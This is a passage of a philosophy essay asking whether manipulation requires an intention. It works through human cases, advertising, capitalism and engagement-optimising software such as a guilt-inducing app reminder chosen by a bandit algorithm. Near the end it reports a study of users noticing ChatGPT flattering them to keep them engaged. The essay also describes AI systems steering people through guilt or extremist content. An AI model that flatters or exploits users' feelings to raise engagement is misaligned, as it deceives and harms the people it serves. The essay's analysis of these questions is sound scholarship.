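Bowers also suggests that we can see manipulation in prisons as a normal response to being locked up rather than a sign of illness. It can be a quiet way for prisoners to fight back against a system that has taken away their ordinary freedom. This view changes how we judge the prisoners, but it assumes that they have an aim. A prisoner who charms a guard into allowing an extra phone call is trying to get something, and may have no open way of getting it. Manne makes a similar point about women in societies that treat them as playthings. She thinks this partly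 explains why readers are more forgiving of manipulative heroines than of manipulative men.

### Can we always find a hidden motive?

If Joan can have an aim without knowing it, it seems that anyone can. The widow whose grief changes her children's plans may unconsciously want them at home, and the handsome man whose looks make passers-by envious may unconsciously enjoy their envy. Whenever a critic described manipulation without an attempt, a defender of the attempt condition could reply that the attempt was unconscious, but the condition would then avoid counterexamples only because it excluded nothing.

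This worry confuses what the condition requires with how easily we can check whether someone meets it. If the widow doesn't want her children to change their plans, she isn't manipulating them, whether or not anyone can prove it. Hidden motives also couldn't explain every influence. When the chip in the man's brain malfunctions, for example, we can't attribute the effects to repressed resentment.

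But the critic is right to object to defending the condition by first deciding that someone is manipulative and then inferring that they must have had a hidden aim. That would make the condition useless for deciding disputed cases. We need evidence of the aim that doesn't depend on having already judged the person manipulative.

What people say about themselves is weak evidence. Manne observes that when others accuse us of being manipulative, we usually react first by swearing that we aren't, and that we are often deceiving ourselves. So Joan's sincere denial neither clears nor convicts her. An accuser who took both confession and denial as signs of guilt would find her guilty whatever she said. If our motives are hidden from us, our confessions can be wrong too. Neal is so ready to see a performance in everything he does that he may sometimes be mistaken. Perhaps on some days he sat still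 in the meditation class because he found it peaceful.

Conduct is usually better evidence. Behaviour that continues when it no longer affects anyone suggests that an aim is absent. If Joan keeps sending the same presents to an uncle who, because of dementia, no longer knows who they are from, she is probably not doing it to make *him* feel guilty. If the patient panics just as badly on nights when the nurse has already left, we have some reason to think her panic isn't an attempt to keep the nurse at work.

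This evidence has limits. People persist for a while with things that have stopped working, so it matters how long the behaviour has gone on and whether the person has noticed that it has no effect. Joan might also be hoping to impress the uncle's daughter, who opens the parcels. And if the behaviour does stop when nobody is there, that doesn't prove the person had an aim. A frightened child may happen to stop crying as her mother leaves the room because she has seen the cat.

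We can therefore also look at what the behaviour responds to. If Joan wants her relatives to feel guilty, we would expect her to spend most on those who neglect her, and less on a nephew once he starts visiting. If she spends the same on everyone every year, that motive is less likely. Her reactions are evidence too, since someone who wanted to cause guilt would be a little disappointed by a cheerful thank-you letter, whereas Ruth would be delighted.

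A more direct test is to tell Joan, kindly, that her presents make people feel guilty. If she doesn't want that and cares how they feel, she will probably be upset and ask what they would prefer. If she carries on as before, that is some evidence of a hidden aim, but she may just not care how they feel, like Irving when he couldn't be bothered to change the subject at dinner.

No single test of this kind is decisive, because an accuser could explain away any one result. But if Joan gave equally to everyone, was happy when her relatives were happy, and stopped as soon as she learned how they felt, an accuser would have no reason left to insist that she was trying to make them feel guilty.

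## Influence that nobody aims at

Joan may want something from her relatives, consciously or unconsciously. Some philosophers think an influence can be manipulation even when nobody has such a wish. They may give an influence-centred account, which defines manipulation by the kind of influence and doesn't mention the influencer's state of mind.

Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, says that manipulation is "directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions" so that the person falls short of the ideals for them, in ways that typically aren't in the person's self-interest or probably aren't in the present context. Noggle's 1996 definition is similar, but it describes what the influencer is trying to do, while Barnhill's describes only what happens to the target. In an earlier workshop draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By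 This Paper*, Barnhill had written that manipulation is "intentionally directly influencing" someone in this way. The 2014 definition drops "intentionally", and she stays neutral on whether manipulation has to be intentional.

Barnhill includes self-interest in her definition because she thinks Noggle's is too broad. In two of her invented cases, George W. Bush is unsure whether to approve torture and illegal wiretapping. In one, Dick Cheney wins him over by flattering his image of himself as a tough cowboy. In the other, Karl Rove tells him that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected. Making people act too selfishly also makes them fall short of ideals, but Barnhill thinks appealing to someone's self-interest, as Rove does, needn't be manipulative, and she says that only Cheney manipulates Bush.

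In another pair of cases, someone selling a house bakes cookies before a viewing because the smell will make buyers keener, and a baker puts fresh cookies in an open window because the smell will bring in customers. Barnhill considers the seller manipulative but not the baker. Both are trying to influence people with a smell, so the cases show only that having such an aim isn't enough for manipulation, which Baron accepts.

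We can test whether an aim is necessary by removing it from the example. Suppose the seller bakes the cookies for her daughter's birthday and has forgotten that anyone is coming to see the house. The buyers love the smell and offer more than they had planned. They have made the same mistake as before, for the same reason, but if they found out about the birthday, they could hardly accuse her of manipulating them. Barnhill's draft correctly implies that she didn't. The 2014 definition seems to imply that she did, though since Barnhill is neutral about intent, she could put the adverb back.

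### Advertising and capitalism

Allen Wood isn't neutral. He thinks there can be manipulation without a manipulator, and capitalism and advertising are among his examples.

This view is appealing partly because it fits Wood's preference for a definition without a moral judgment. We could perhaps find out that a market wears down people's judgment and so gets them to buy things that do them no good, without knowing what any seller intended. If we had to find a guilty person before we could call this manipulation, we might overlook the harm whenever nobody was guilty.

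Advertising is the easier of his two examples for Baron to answer. She replies that advertisers manipulate people but the institution of advertising does not. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire", and compared its target to a man assailed by demons who give him a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. Demons presumably do this on purpose, as advertisers do. We can still call advertising manipulative, much as we call a city violent when many of its people are violent. Similarly, Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, lists what advertisers, shops and website designers do to get our money and attention, then says that our culture is manipulative "in its core" if consumerism is unavoidably manipulative.

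Capitalism is a harder case, because it can influence people in ways that no seller planned. Suppose a family with four children buys a large car. Their neighbours start to find their own cars shabby, and within a few years they are all in debt for cars they didn't need. The family didn't want to make anyone feel this way. If this happens mainly in societies where people judge each other by what they own, and if capitalism produces such societies, Wood could say that capitalism has manipulated the neighbours.

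Baron can agree that something bad has happened and that the economic system is to blame. She could call what happened "pressure", just as she prefers "force" to "coercion" when nobody is doing the coercing. I think her position is stronger here, because we learn nothing new about the neighbours by saying that capitalism manipulated them. But people do talk about systems this way, and it isn't obvious that they are all speaking figuratively.

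Baron also argues from the way we apologise. Jongepier and Klenk quote her example of someone who says sorry for manipulating you, then adds that they didn't mean to, didn't realise they were doing it and would never have acted that way had they known. This sounds strange, whereas it would be normal to say the same about hurting your feelings. Baron thinks the apology sounds strange because it suggests that manipulation can be unintentional.

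The example is persuasive, though it needs some care. Joan might say something similar after a long talk with her sister, and it would make sense if she meant that she now saw what she had been trying to do. But if she meant that she had never wanted anything from her relatives, it wouldn't make sense, and she should say instead that she hadn't manipulated them.

Even so, nobody expects capitalism to apologize, so the example supports the attempt condition for people but does little to undermine Wood's claim about institutions. Jongepier and Klenk mention that manipulation may always be a reason for blame or praise, and that we usually blame or praise only those who can form intentions. This point has the same limit, because Wood can accept that capitalism isn't to blame in the way a person would be and still think it manipulates people.

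### A streak of mud and a stranger at dinner

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson argue more directly against influence-centred accounts in "Manipulative Machines" (2022). They want to defend an account of this kind but think the simplest version fails. In one of their examples, superstitious Jane mistakes a streak of mud for a crack. Suppose she steps into the road to avoid it.

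Their other example also appears in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short restatement of the argument. Daniel has left a destructive relationship in which he and his partner both drank too much, and he has been sober for three months. At dinner with friends, he sees someone who looks very much like his ex and suddenly longs to get drunk and relive the excitement of their early days together. The stranger has influenced his desires directly rather than through his reasoning.

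We can set the argument out like this:

1. If manipulation depends only on the kind of influence, then whatever influences people in the relevant way manipulates them.
2. The mud influences Jane in the relevant way, and the stranger influences Daniel in the relevant way.
3. So if manipulation depends only on the kind of influence, the mud manipulates Jane and the stranger manipulates Daniel.
4. The mud doesn't manipulate Jane, and the stranger doesn't manipulate Daniel.
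5. So manipulation depends on something besides the kind of influence.

The argument doesn't establish what the missing element is. It could be an aim or anything else that the mud and the stranger both lack.

The mud influences Jane in the relevant way, even though walking around mud is good for her shoes. On Barnhill's definition, the person must fall short in ways that are *typically* against her interests, and believing in cracks that aren't there is typically against a person's interests, even if it occasionally protects her shoes. In this case, the belief also leads Jane to step into the road, which is dangerous.

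A better reply is that only people can manipulate. This excludes the mud without appealing to aims. It also excludes capitalism, so Wood can't use it, but Barnhill could. However, it doesn't exclude the stranger, who is a person. We could add that manipulators have to *do* something, since the stranger only sits there looking like Daniel's ex. But suppose the stranger also laughs like her and orders a bottle of the wine she and Daniel used to drink. Those are actions, and they make things much worse for Daniel, yet the stranger still isn't manipulating him.

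If the stranger knew about Daniel and had come to the restaurant to tempt him, ordering the wine would be manipulative. This change adds an aim but leaves the influence on Daniel exactly as it was, so it is natural to conclude that the aim was the missing element.

### Could the mud manipulate Jane after all?

A defender of a purely influence-centred account could accept that the mud manipulates Jane. Ordinary judgments about odd cases can be revised, and a simple theory may justify accepting a few surprising results. "Manipulation" also already has broader uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues use it more or less to mean "influence" when they study how people affect each other's behaviour.

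Buss's usage doesn't help much, because someone who calls any influence manipulation doesn't need a definition like Barnhill's. On that usage, Rove manipulates Bush as much as Cheney does, and a teacher manipulates her pupils when she explains long division. Barnhill and Wood are trying to identify a narrower kind of influence that is at least often objectionable, and the mud is a poor example of it.

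A comparison with deception may explain why. We say that appearances deceive us and that the light on a wet road fooled a driver, and Jane could quite normally say that the mud had fooled her. So ordinary English lets us describe some of what people do to each other without implying that anyone was trying to do it. If "manipulate" worked like this, we would expect to hear that the light manipulated the driver, but we never do.

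One could also say that Jane has *been manipulated* although nothing manipulated her. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) allows in a note that the result of being manipulated may occur without an intention to manipulate. This seems right if it means that we can recognise the typical results of manipulation before we know who is behind them. Daniel's friends might see him staring at the wine list and suspect that somebody had manipulated him. But once they learned how the stranger came to be there, they would drop the suspicion rather than say that he had been manipulated by nobody.

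### Influences that are there because they work

Pepp and her co-authors accept the argument about the mud and the stranger, but they don't conclude that manipulation needs an aim. Instead, they propose an explanatory condition, that an influence is manipulation only if the feature exerting it is there partly because it tends to have that influence. They also keep the requirement about the kind of influence, which Cardiff University describes as bypassing people's rational decision-making. They have recommendation algorithms in mind, but the condition applies equally to anything else.

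The mud doesn't meet the condition. A lorry, say, dropped it on the pavement, and it would be there even if nobody ever mistook mud for a crack. It has nothing to do with Jane's superstition, and the stranger's face likewise has nothing to do with Daniel's weakness for drink. The condition would be met if somebody had drawn the streak to see who would jump over it, or if the stranger had dressed up as Daniel's ex, and these cases do look like manipulation.

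The condition also gives good results for the two sellers and for Joan. One seller bakes for the viewing because the smell tends to make buyers keener, while the other bakes for her daughter, and the smell's effect on buyers is no part of her reason. Joan's presents meet the condition if she keeps sending them partly because they make her relatives feel guilty, but not if she sends them only because she is lonely. So the condition can distinguish manipulative presents from innocent ones even if we don't decide whether Joan has an unconscious intention or only a motive.

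The explanatory condition supports part of what Wood says about advertising. Suppose a gravy company tries forty posters and keeps the one that sells the most. That poster shows a large family at dinner, and it works because it makes people who eat alone feel lonely. Nobody at the company knows this. They assume customers like the colours. The poster is still up partly because it plays on people's loneliness, so it meets the condition.

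Baron can agree that there is manipulation here. The staff are trying to get people to buy gravy, and they keep whichever poster succeeds without caring how it works. That looks like an aim combined with too little concern. She and the four authors would disagree about whether the staff or the poster manipulates people, but both can condemn the campaign. If the company had kept the poster because it was the cheapest to print, neither the poster nor the staff would be exploiting anyone's loneliness, though the poster might still make a widower buy gravy he didn't need.

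Under the explanatory condition, whether capitalism manipulates people is a question about history and economics. Capitalism could meet the condition if it survives partly because it gets people to want things they wouldn't choose on reflection, but not if it survives for other reasons and the neighbours' envy is a side effect. Wood might find this disappointing, because the victims' experience could be the same either way. But we at least know what somebody would have to show before claiming that capitalism manipulates people.

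### An orchid, a newborn and a joke

The condition was designed to exclude the mud and the stranger, so its success with them isn't very strong evidence for it. New cases are a better test, especially those in which a feature exists because of its effect even though nobody is aiming at that effect.

Some orchids look and smell so much like female wasps that males try to mate with them, and so carry pollen between flowers. The flowers look and smell like this because it attracts the wasps. A biologist might well say that the orchid manipulates the wasp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a morally neutral use of the word may be best for scientific studies of how organisms affect each other's behaviour. But this use may have little to do with Irving and Tonya. Pepp and her co-authors can exclude the orchid anyway, on the grounds that wasps have no rational decision-making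 to bypass.

Suppose the parents of a newborn have decided, after talking to their doctor, to wait five minutes before going to him when he cries at night. They know that he is fed, dry and well. One night the father holds out for one minute and then goes in, still thinking that he should have waited. The crying led him to act against his own judgment. Babies presumably cry as they do because crying brings adults, and it brings them partly because it is so hard to think while a baby is screaming.

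So the cry seems to meet both requirements. But a newborn isn't trying to make anyone come, and hardly anyone would seriously say that he had manipulated his father. One might answer that crying evolved because it gets parents to look after their children, which they have good reason to do, and that the father's lapse is a side effect. That is partly true, but parents could also have learned from a gentle hum that the baby needed something, and a hum wouldn't have worked as well precisely because they could have ignored it.

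Jokes are a milder case. People retell a joke because it makes others laugh, and listeners laugh before they have decided whether it is funny. An ordinary joke is no problem for the explanatory condition, since laughing at something funny isn't a failure. But suppose the joke is about how stupid people from the next town are. Listeners enjoy it partly because they enjoy feeling superior, and each time they hear it they think a little less of the next town, without any evidence. The people who tell it only want to make their friends laugh. The joke survives partly because of the contempt it stirs up, so the condition seems to be met. I think the joke spreads a prejudice and people should stop telling it, but I don't think it manipulates those who hear it.

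The hardest case involves an adult, the earlier patient who panics when her favourite nurse is about to go off duty. In this version, her attacks were rare at first. Each time, the nurse stayed, and the patient's enormous relief made another attack slightly more likely. A year later she panics most evenings. The nurse thinks that staying is bad for both of them, but she gives in. The patient hates the attacks and has asked her doctors to help her stop them.

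Her panic occurs partly because it keeps the nurse on the ward. It can therefore count as manipulation under the explanatory condition, but not under the attempt condition unless she has a hidden wish to keep the nurse there. Calling it manipulation seems harsh, but I am less confident about the patient than about the newborn, because her learned response is beginning to look like an unconscious aim.

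### A thinner kind of aim?

The attempt condition and the explanatory condition often agree because people's aims commonly explain why an influence is there. People who try to influence someone usually act as they do because they expect it to work. When we asked whether Tonya would have gone on crying in front of Irving if it had had no effect on him, we were asking both about her aim and about whether the effect helped to explain her tears. Natural selection and habit can also explain an influence.

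So one could say that Pepp and her co-authors still require manipulation to have an aim, but a less demanding kind of aim. Biologists say that the heart is *for* pumping blood, and many philosophers think this means roughly that animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. In that sense, the orchid's smell is for attracting wasps and the baby's cry is for bringing his parents. If this kind of purpose counts as an aim, the explanatory condition is a looser version of the attempt condition.

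Having a purpose in the biologist's sense isn't the same as trying, because someone who is trying can change methods. If Joan's relatives stopped feeling guilty about her presents, she might start telling them about her bad hip. If wasps stopped coming to the orchid, it would go on smelling the same, though later generations might or might not smell different. The patient's panic can become more or less frequent, but it can't turn into flattery just because flattery would keep the nurse there longer. This is a reason to deny that the patient has an aim, even though her panic depends on its results. It also suggests why software that can switch between many methods is harder to classify.

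The explanatory condition has a further problem if it is meant to replace the attempt condition. Imagine that Irving reads in a magazine, which falsely claims it, that people become obedient if you mention a childhood pet. He wants Tonya to lend him money and doesn't care how he gets her to agree, so he tries it on her. By chance she has been thinking about her old dog all day. She bursts into tears, and in that state she says yes.

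Irving seems to have manipulated Tonya. He tried to make her agree by a method he thought would get around her judgment, and it did. He mentioned the dog because he *believed* that mentioning pets tends to have this effect. It doesn't, so a real tendency can't be the reason he mentioned it. The authors could reply that mentioning pets did tend to have this effect on Tonya that day. That is true, but it isn't why he did it, because he knew nothing about her day.

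They could revise the condition to require that the feature be there either because it tends to have the influence or because someone thinks it does. That would include Irving, but the second alternative describes someone choosing a method for the effect they expect it to have, which is more or less an attempt. The revised condition would therefore contain the attempt condition. The first alternative would add only cases where an influence is there because of its effects and nobody is aiming at them, such as the newborn and the joke, and those don't seem to be manipulation.

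This doesn't prove that there are no good examples of that kind. Cardiff University defends the condition mainly because of algorithms, and could be right about them even if the newborn example shows that more has to be added.

### Typical but not necessary

Perhaps we have been expecting too much precision. Felicia Ackerman suggested in 1995 that "manipulation" has what William Alston called combinatorial vagueness. Many conditions bear on whether the word applies, but we can't say exactly which combinations of them are necessary or sufficient.

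Barnhill is tempted by Ackerman's view that an influence might lack any one of sixteen conditions and still be manipulation because it has enough of the others. Some of the conditions Barnhill lists describe the influencer's skill, such as shrewdness, artfulness and subtlety. Others describe the effect on the target, such as inhibiting rational deliberation or playing on non-rational impulses. The list also includes deceptiveness, pressure, unethicalness, ulterior motives and an aim to benefit the manipulator.

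This is plausible for most of the list. A clumsy guilt trip is still manipulative, so manipulation needn't be subtle. In one of Barnhill's examples, a nurse gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by asking flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. She manipulates him for his own benefit, so the aim needn't be selfish. But a selfish aim is much more specific than an aim to steer someone, so manipulation could still require an aim to steer. The nurse has that aim, since she obviously wants the patient to take his medicine.

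Several of Ackerman's conditions are also hard to imagine without somebody who wants something. Mud, for example, can't be devious or have ulterior motives. The attempt condition might therefore be true even if everything else Ackerman says is correct, since the sixteen conditions could still combine in many ways among influences that have an aim.

Shlomo Cohen has worked out a similar view in more detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that to regard an influence as manipulation is to find a certain metaphor apt, that of operating a person like a mechanism. How apt it is depends on six features:

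- The influencer intends "to influence in a mechanifying way".
- The influence works by getting into the target's head.
- It exploits the target's psychological vulnerabilities.
- It isn't transparent.
- It has effects that the target doesn't want.
- It departs from what we would expect in the situation.

The intention is only one of the six, so on this view an influence without it could still be fairly close to a clear case of manipulation.

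We can test this on Daniel's case. The stranger's appearance certainly affects his mind, and it exploits a vulnerability, if a weakness can be exploited unintentionally. If Daniel doesn't realise why he suddenly wants a drink, the influence isn't transparent either. He would much rather not have the desire, and people don't expect to meet a double of their ex at dinner. So the case has, or nearly has, five of the six features. If all six mattered about equally, it should look like a slightly flawed case of manipulation, but it doesn't look like manipulation at all.

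Removing any of the other features has a much smaller effect. Guilt trips are often transparent, and some families expect them. The nurse's patient may be glad to have taken his medicine. These cases are still manipulation, or at least borderline. This suggests that intention is more than one feature among six, although Cohen could reply that it has more weight than the others.

His metaphor supports the same conclusion. We normally think that someone operates a mechanism because they want it to do something. One gear can also turn another, so one could stretch the metaphor to cover influences that nobody directs, but "operating" would no longer be a good word for what happens.

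Cohen himself doesn't seem to be looking for manipulation without an aim. In *An Elusive Concept* he says that manipulations are a subset of "all actions aimed at influencing people", and that they are meant to move us in the direction the manipulator wants. He describes this as more or less uncontroversial, but he doubts that anyone can say precisely which of these actions are manipulation.

Cohen's examples fit this starting point. He imagines an ordinary morning full of manipulation, beginning with an alarm clot that you have set ten minutes fast to hurry yourself out of bed, and toothpaste that contains a white pigment to make you believe it whitens your teeth. Someone has arranged each of these for its effect. Cohen also lists ignoring people, but in his example the manipulator ignores the target to make him seek her company. If she ignored him because she was busy, he might want her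 company just as much, but she wouldn't be manipulating him.

One can agree with Cohen that manipulation has no exact definition and still accept that it requires an aim, because many vague concepts have necessary conditions. Baldness, for example, has no exact threshold, but a man with a full head of hair can't be bald.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Gibert thinks we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. Barnhill has also come to think that it often matters more to ask what feature of an influence makes people call it manipulative, and whether influence with that feature is a problem. This is good advice for someone deciding whether to take down the gravy poster, since making lonely people lonelier to sell gravy is probably a bad idea whether or not it is manipulation. It is less useful to someone whose friend has accused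 them of manipulation, because they will want to know whether it is a good defense that they weren't trying to get anything.

### What ordinary speakers would say

Much of this depends on judgments, mostly philosophers' own, about what would be odd to say. There seems to be little survey evidence on whether ordinary speakers apply the word "manipulate" when nobody intended the influence.

In the psychological research reported in *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw present cases where an agent acts immorally under a constraint that a third party brought about. They ask whether people blame the agent less if the third party intended the immoral act. They conclude that such intentions alter people's moral judgments by changing how they reason about causes. This suggests that ordinary people care whether somebody planned an influence. But the studies measure how much people blame the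 person being influenced, and someone could think that a plan reduces this person's blame without thinking that manipulation requires a plan.

Jongepier and Klenk doubt that we can learn much about the nature of manipulation from surveys of laypeople, especially if the concept turns out to be a technical one that takes expertise to grasp. They also have doubts about philosophers' intuitions, which may reflect the habits of a few rich Western societies. The doubt about surveys seems less serious for the attempt condition than it might be for other claims about manipulation. Baron's odd apology is supposed to sound odd to anyone who speaks the language, so it would be a real problem for her if most people found nothing wrong with it.

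A useful survey would keep the influence the same and vary only the reason for it. One group could read about the seller who bakes cookies for the viewing, and another about the seller who bakes them for a birthday. A third could read about a house that always smells of cookies because a previous owner noticed that it sold faster that way and left a scented candle in the cupboard, which the present seller doesn't know about. Participants would say whether the buyers were manipulated and whether the present seller manipulated them, since they might say yes to only one. The researchers would also have to ask what each participant thought the seller wanted, because some readers of the birthday version will suspect that she remembered the viewing. If those readers call her manipulative, they are agreeing with Baron.

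## Whether technologies can manipulate

In the third house of that imagined survey, a previous owner had noticed that the smell of cookies sold houses. But software can come to use an influence because it works, even if nobody has noticed that it does.

Suppose a small company makes an app for learning Italian. A copywriter spends an afternoon writing four reminders, all of which she means to be friendly. A program sends each one to 1,000 users who haven't opened the app for two days, and counts how many come back within two hours. These are the results (all the numbers are invented):

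| Reminder | Users who came back, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| "Your next lesson is ready" | 50 |
| "Learn five new words today" | 60 |
| "Ciao! Got ten minutes?" | 70 |
| "We waited for you yesterday" | 120 |

From then on, the program sends everyone the last reminder. It works because it makes people feel guilty, as if they had let somebody down, though nobody had waited for them and many had sensibly decided to take a few days off. The copywriter didn't foresee this. The engineer who built the program has never read the reminders, and the product manager only sees a graph of returning users going up.

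Real companies use programs of this kind. Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* describes how the language-learning company began choosing its practice reminders with a bandit algorithm, which it presented at a conference in 2020. Such an algorithm chooses repeatedly between the same options and gradually favours those that get the best results, in this case completed lessons. Duolingo's staff wrote the reminders in advance and used the results of about 200 million of those sent to work out which were most likely to get people to practise. The company jokes that most of us have swiped one away and "probably felt a bit guilty". That doesn't show that guilt explains why some reminders worked better than others, and most of these learners presumably wanted help with practising every day. In the invented case, we can stipulate that guilt brings people back.

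### No intention, no manipulation

One answer is that the program doesn't manipulate anybody, because it has no intentions. It consists of four numbers and a rule for picking the largest. Baron could say about it, as she does about the institution of advertising, that if there is any manipulation, people are doing it.

It isn't obvious that the users are being manipulated. Noggle's 1996 definition requires somebody to be trying to make them feel guiltier than they should, and nobody at the company is. On that definition there is no manipulation, so nobody is to blame for any. The users could still complain that the company had been careless, as diners might after a restaurant served them bad oysters.

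But the oysters are a poor comparison, because the restaurant gained nothing by making its customers ill, whereas the company gets people back by making them feel guilty. About 70 of the 120 who returned would presumably have stayed away with the plainest reminder, and the program selects the one that induces guilt because it brings those 70 back. A user who learned this would probably want to accuse the company of more than carelessness.

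### Manipulation in a loose sense

In their chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Pepp and her co-authors consider a way to say that machines "manipulate" without crediting them with intentions. We might say that a crime scene suggests a burglary or casts doubt on an alibi. Nobody thinks the scene is testifying, but talking this way is useful because the scene can be as good evidence as a witness. Similarly, it may be useful to call a program a manipulator because it affects users much as a manipulator would. People can talk this way even if they think that only beings with intentions can really manipulate, or that there is no interesting fact about what "really" counts.

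This way of talking could be useful, because if someone told the product manager that the app was manipulating people, she would know roughly what to look for. It doesn't imply that the program is to blame, but it doesn't imply that anyone else is either, so the company could accept the description and still deny that it had anything to apologise for. It also needs limits, because the streak of mud affects Jane much as a practical joker would, and calling the mud a manipulator is no more useful in a loose sense than in a strict one.

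Sven Nyholm's chapter in the same book is about technological manipulation and threats to meaning in life. Someone worried about such threats may not need to decide whether the program literally manipulates people. Suppose a woman has studied Italian for three years, mainly to quieten the feeling that she was letting an app down. She might wonder how far this had ever been her own project, and something *like* manipulation by the app would be enough to explain her unease. What the app did is considerably like manipulation, since it repeatedly played on her guilt to get her to do something. But this doesn't settle whether the app resembles manipulators in the respect that makes them blameworthy.

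### Klenk's two questions

On Klenk's account, manipulators choose a method because it works, not because it shows people their reasons. The program fits this description closely. It sends the guilty reminder because of the 120, and its calculation doesn't include whether a reminder helps anyone see a reason to practise.

However, Klenk calls this fault negligence, and only something that can take care can be negligent. The program can't take care, just as a branch that falls on a parked car can't. To count the program as a manipulator on this basis, we would have to say that the absence of care is enough, even in something incapable of it.

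Klenk avoids this difficulty by asking what it takes for a person to *be manipulated*, rather than whether technology manipulates. He answers that behaviour is manipulated if and only if, and because, an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. Iago wrongs Othello, and this wrong explains what Othello believes and does. If a bad dream had given Othello the same false belief, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, his belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how he came to have it. Klenk also imagines Iago turning out to be a cyborg. This wouldn't change what was wrong with Othello's belief, so Klenk concludes that technology can cause manipulated behaviour whether or not it has any agency.

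On this view, the users of the Italian app have been manipulated if someone wronged them by sending reminders that work through undeserved guilt. Perhaps someone did, since the users let the app send notifications to help them learn, and the company used that permission to make them feel bad. The blame falls on whoever is responsible for the injustice, presumably the company. Klenk's view also gives the right result for Daniel and the stranger at dinner, because the stranger did him no injustice.

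But injustices often change what people do without manipulating them. Klenk mentions Langdon Winner's example of underpasses intentionally built too low, which kept certain classes of people from reaching desirable places for recreation. The injustice explains why those people went elsewhere, but it would be odd to say that they were manipulated, because they had simply been shut out. Whether such cases count as manipulation therefore depends on what it means to explain behaviour "in the relevant sense". The obvious way to exclude the underpasses is to require that the injustice affect people's minds in a manipulative way, but we would then need to know which ways of affecting minds are manipulative.

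### The program as the manipulator

The explanatory condition gives a simpler answer. The reminder is there partly because it tends to make people act out of guilt, so it can be manipulation even though nobody planned it. Cardiff University describes a similar imaginary case, in which an Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, measured by how long they watch and what they click on. It ends up showing extreme right-wing propaganda alongside advertisements for guns, because people who are horrified by the videos keep watching, as do people who like them. The engineer had no idea this would happen.

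According to the post, the algorithm is the manipulator, but the company has a duty to take proper precautions before releasing it. This separates manipulating people from being to blame for it. Similarly, when a dog bites a postman, we blame the owner if he knew the dog might bite or should have found out.

This answer has an odd consequence for the Italian app. The first 1,000 people who received "We waited for you yesterday" got it because the program was trying out everything on its list, not because of the reminder's effect on people. So under the explanatory condition, they weren't manipulated, but someone who received the same reminder a day later was manipulated, even though both felt equally guilty.

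Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, would probably accept this. They think a definition without intent may be too lax, because it could include a system that behaves manipulatively only while it is exploring, more or less by accident. The two cookie sellers also show that the same smell can be manipulation in one house and not in another. But the two sellers have different aims. The first thousand users and the later ones differ only in whether the program had finished counting, and it is hard to imagine this mattering much to any of them.

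### The careless product manager

We could also trace the manipulation to a person. The product manager wants users to come back, and she lets a program choose the means without taking their feelings into account. So she has an aim and shows too little concern for the users as agents, which is what Baron requires for manipulation.

She might object that she didn't choose guilt. But suppose Irving wants Tonya to lend him his deposit. He writes fifty messages, draws one from a hat each day and sends it to her. He notes which ones make her waver and then sends only those. He has no idea why they work and has never thought about it. He is clearly manipulating her, and finding the right messages by drawing lots is no defence. The manager is doing much the same thing to many more people. Unlike Irving, she never sees which messages work, which makes her more careless than he is.

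Carroll and colleagues are interested in manipulation that designers don't intend, but they stress that designers are still responsible for the safety of their systems. The comparison with Irving goes further, suggesting that the manager is manipulating people herself.

The answer changes if the manager is careful. Suppose she reads every reminder, asks a group of users how each one makes them feel, and throws out the one about waiting. "Ciao! Got ten minutes?" then performs best. But many people learn Italian because of their families, and 40 of the 70 users who came back did so because the message sounded like a grandmother they had rarely bothered to phone. Nobody could have expected this. The reminder remains in use partly because it makes people feel guilty, so the explanatory condition implies that it may be manipulating them. If these users learned all this, they would probably be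 upset about their grandmothers, but they would have little reason to accuse anybody of manipulation. The accusation would make more sense if the manager found out and kept sending the message because it worked so well, but she would then meet Baron's requirements too.

A harder problem is that the aim and the carelessness may belong to different people. In another chapter of the collection, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that when online systems manipulate people by maximising their engagement, the manipulation can't be traced to any individual's intentions and is more like collective action. Suppose the manager set the target years ago and has since left, the copywriter only tries to write friendly sentences, and the engineer only keeps the program running. We may then have to say that the company is trying to get users back and doesn't care how. People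 often say such things about companies, but it is controversial whether a company can have aims that none of its staff have.

Users also disagree about whom to blame. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users attributed ChatGPT's tendency to flatter them to a deliberate business decision to keep them using the product, while some blamed users themselves. Users identified training on human feedback as the main cause in only about 0.05 percent of the discussion. These findings fit the idea that people who feel manipulated tend to look for someone with a motive, though they tell us little about the true cause.

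### Is optimising a way of trying?

So far we have assumed that the program itself isn't trying to do anything. But some researchers define intention for AI systems in a way that doesn't require a mind. If they are right, the program might meet the attempt condition.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They admit that there is no agreement on how to tell. One of the more precise proposals they describe comes from their co-author Henry Ashton, who took his inspiration from criminal law. On his most basic definition, a system intends a result if it meets four conditions, which we can apply both to users' coming back and to their feeling guilty:

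| Condition | The user comes back | The user feels guilty |
|---|---|---|
| The system could have done something else | Yes, it had three other reminders | Yes, for the same reason |
| It can observe when the result occurs | Yes, it counts returning users | No |
| It foresees that its action will cause the result | Perhaps, since it has a record of how often the reminder worked | No |
| The result is beneficial for the system | Yes, if a higher count is a benefit | Not in itself |

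If we read "foresees" and "beneficial" loosely, the program intends to bring people back but doesn't intend to make them feel guilty. People often manipulate each other this way, as Irving did with his talk of floods. So under a definition like Ashton's, a program could meet Baron's first requirement but could not have the further intention to lead people astray that Noggle requires.

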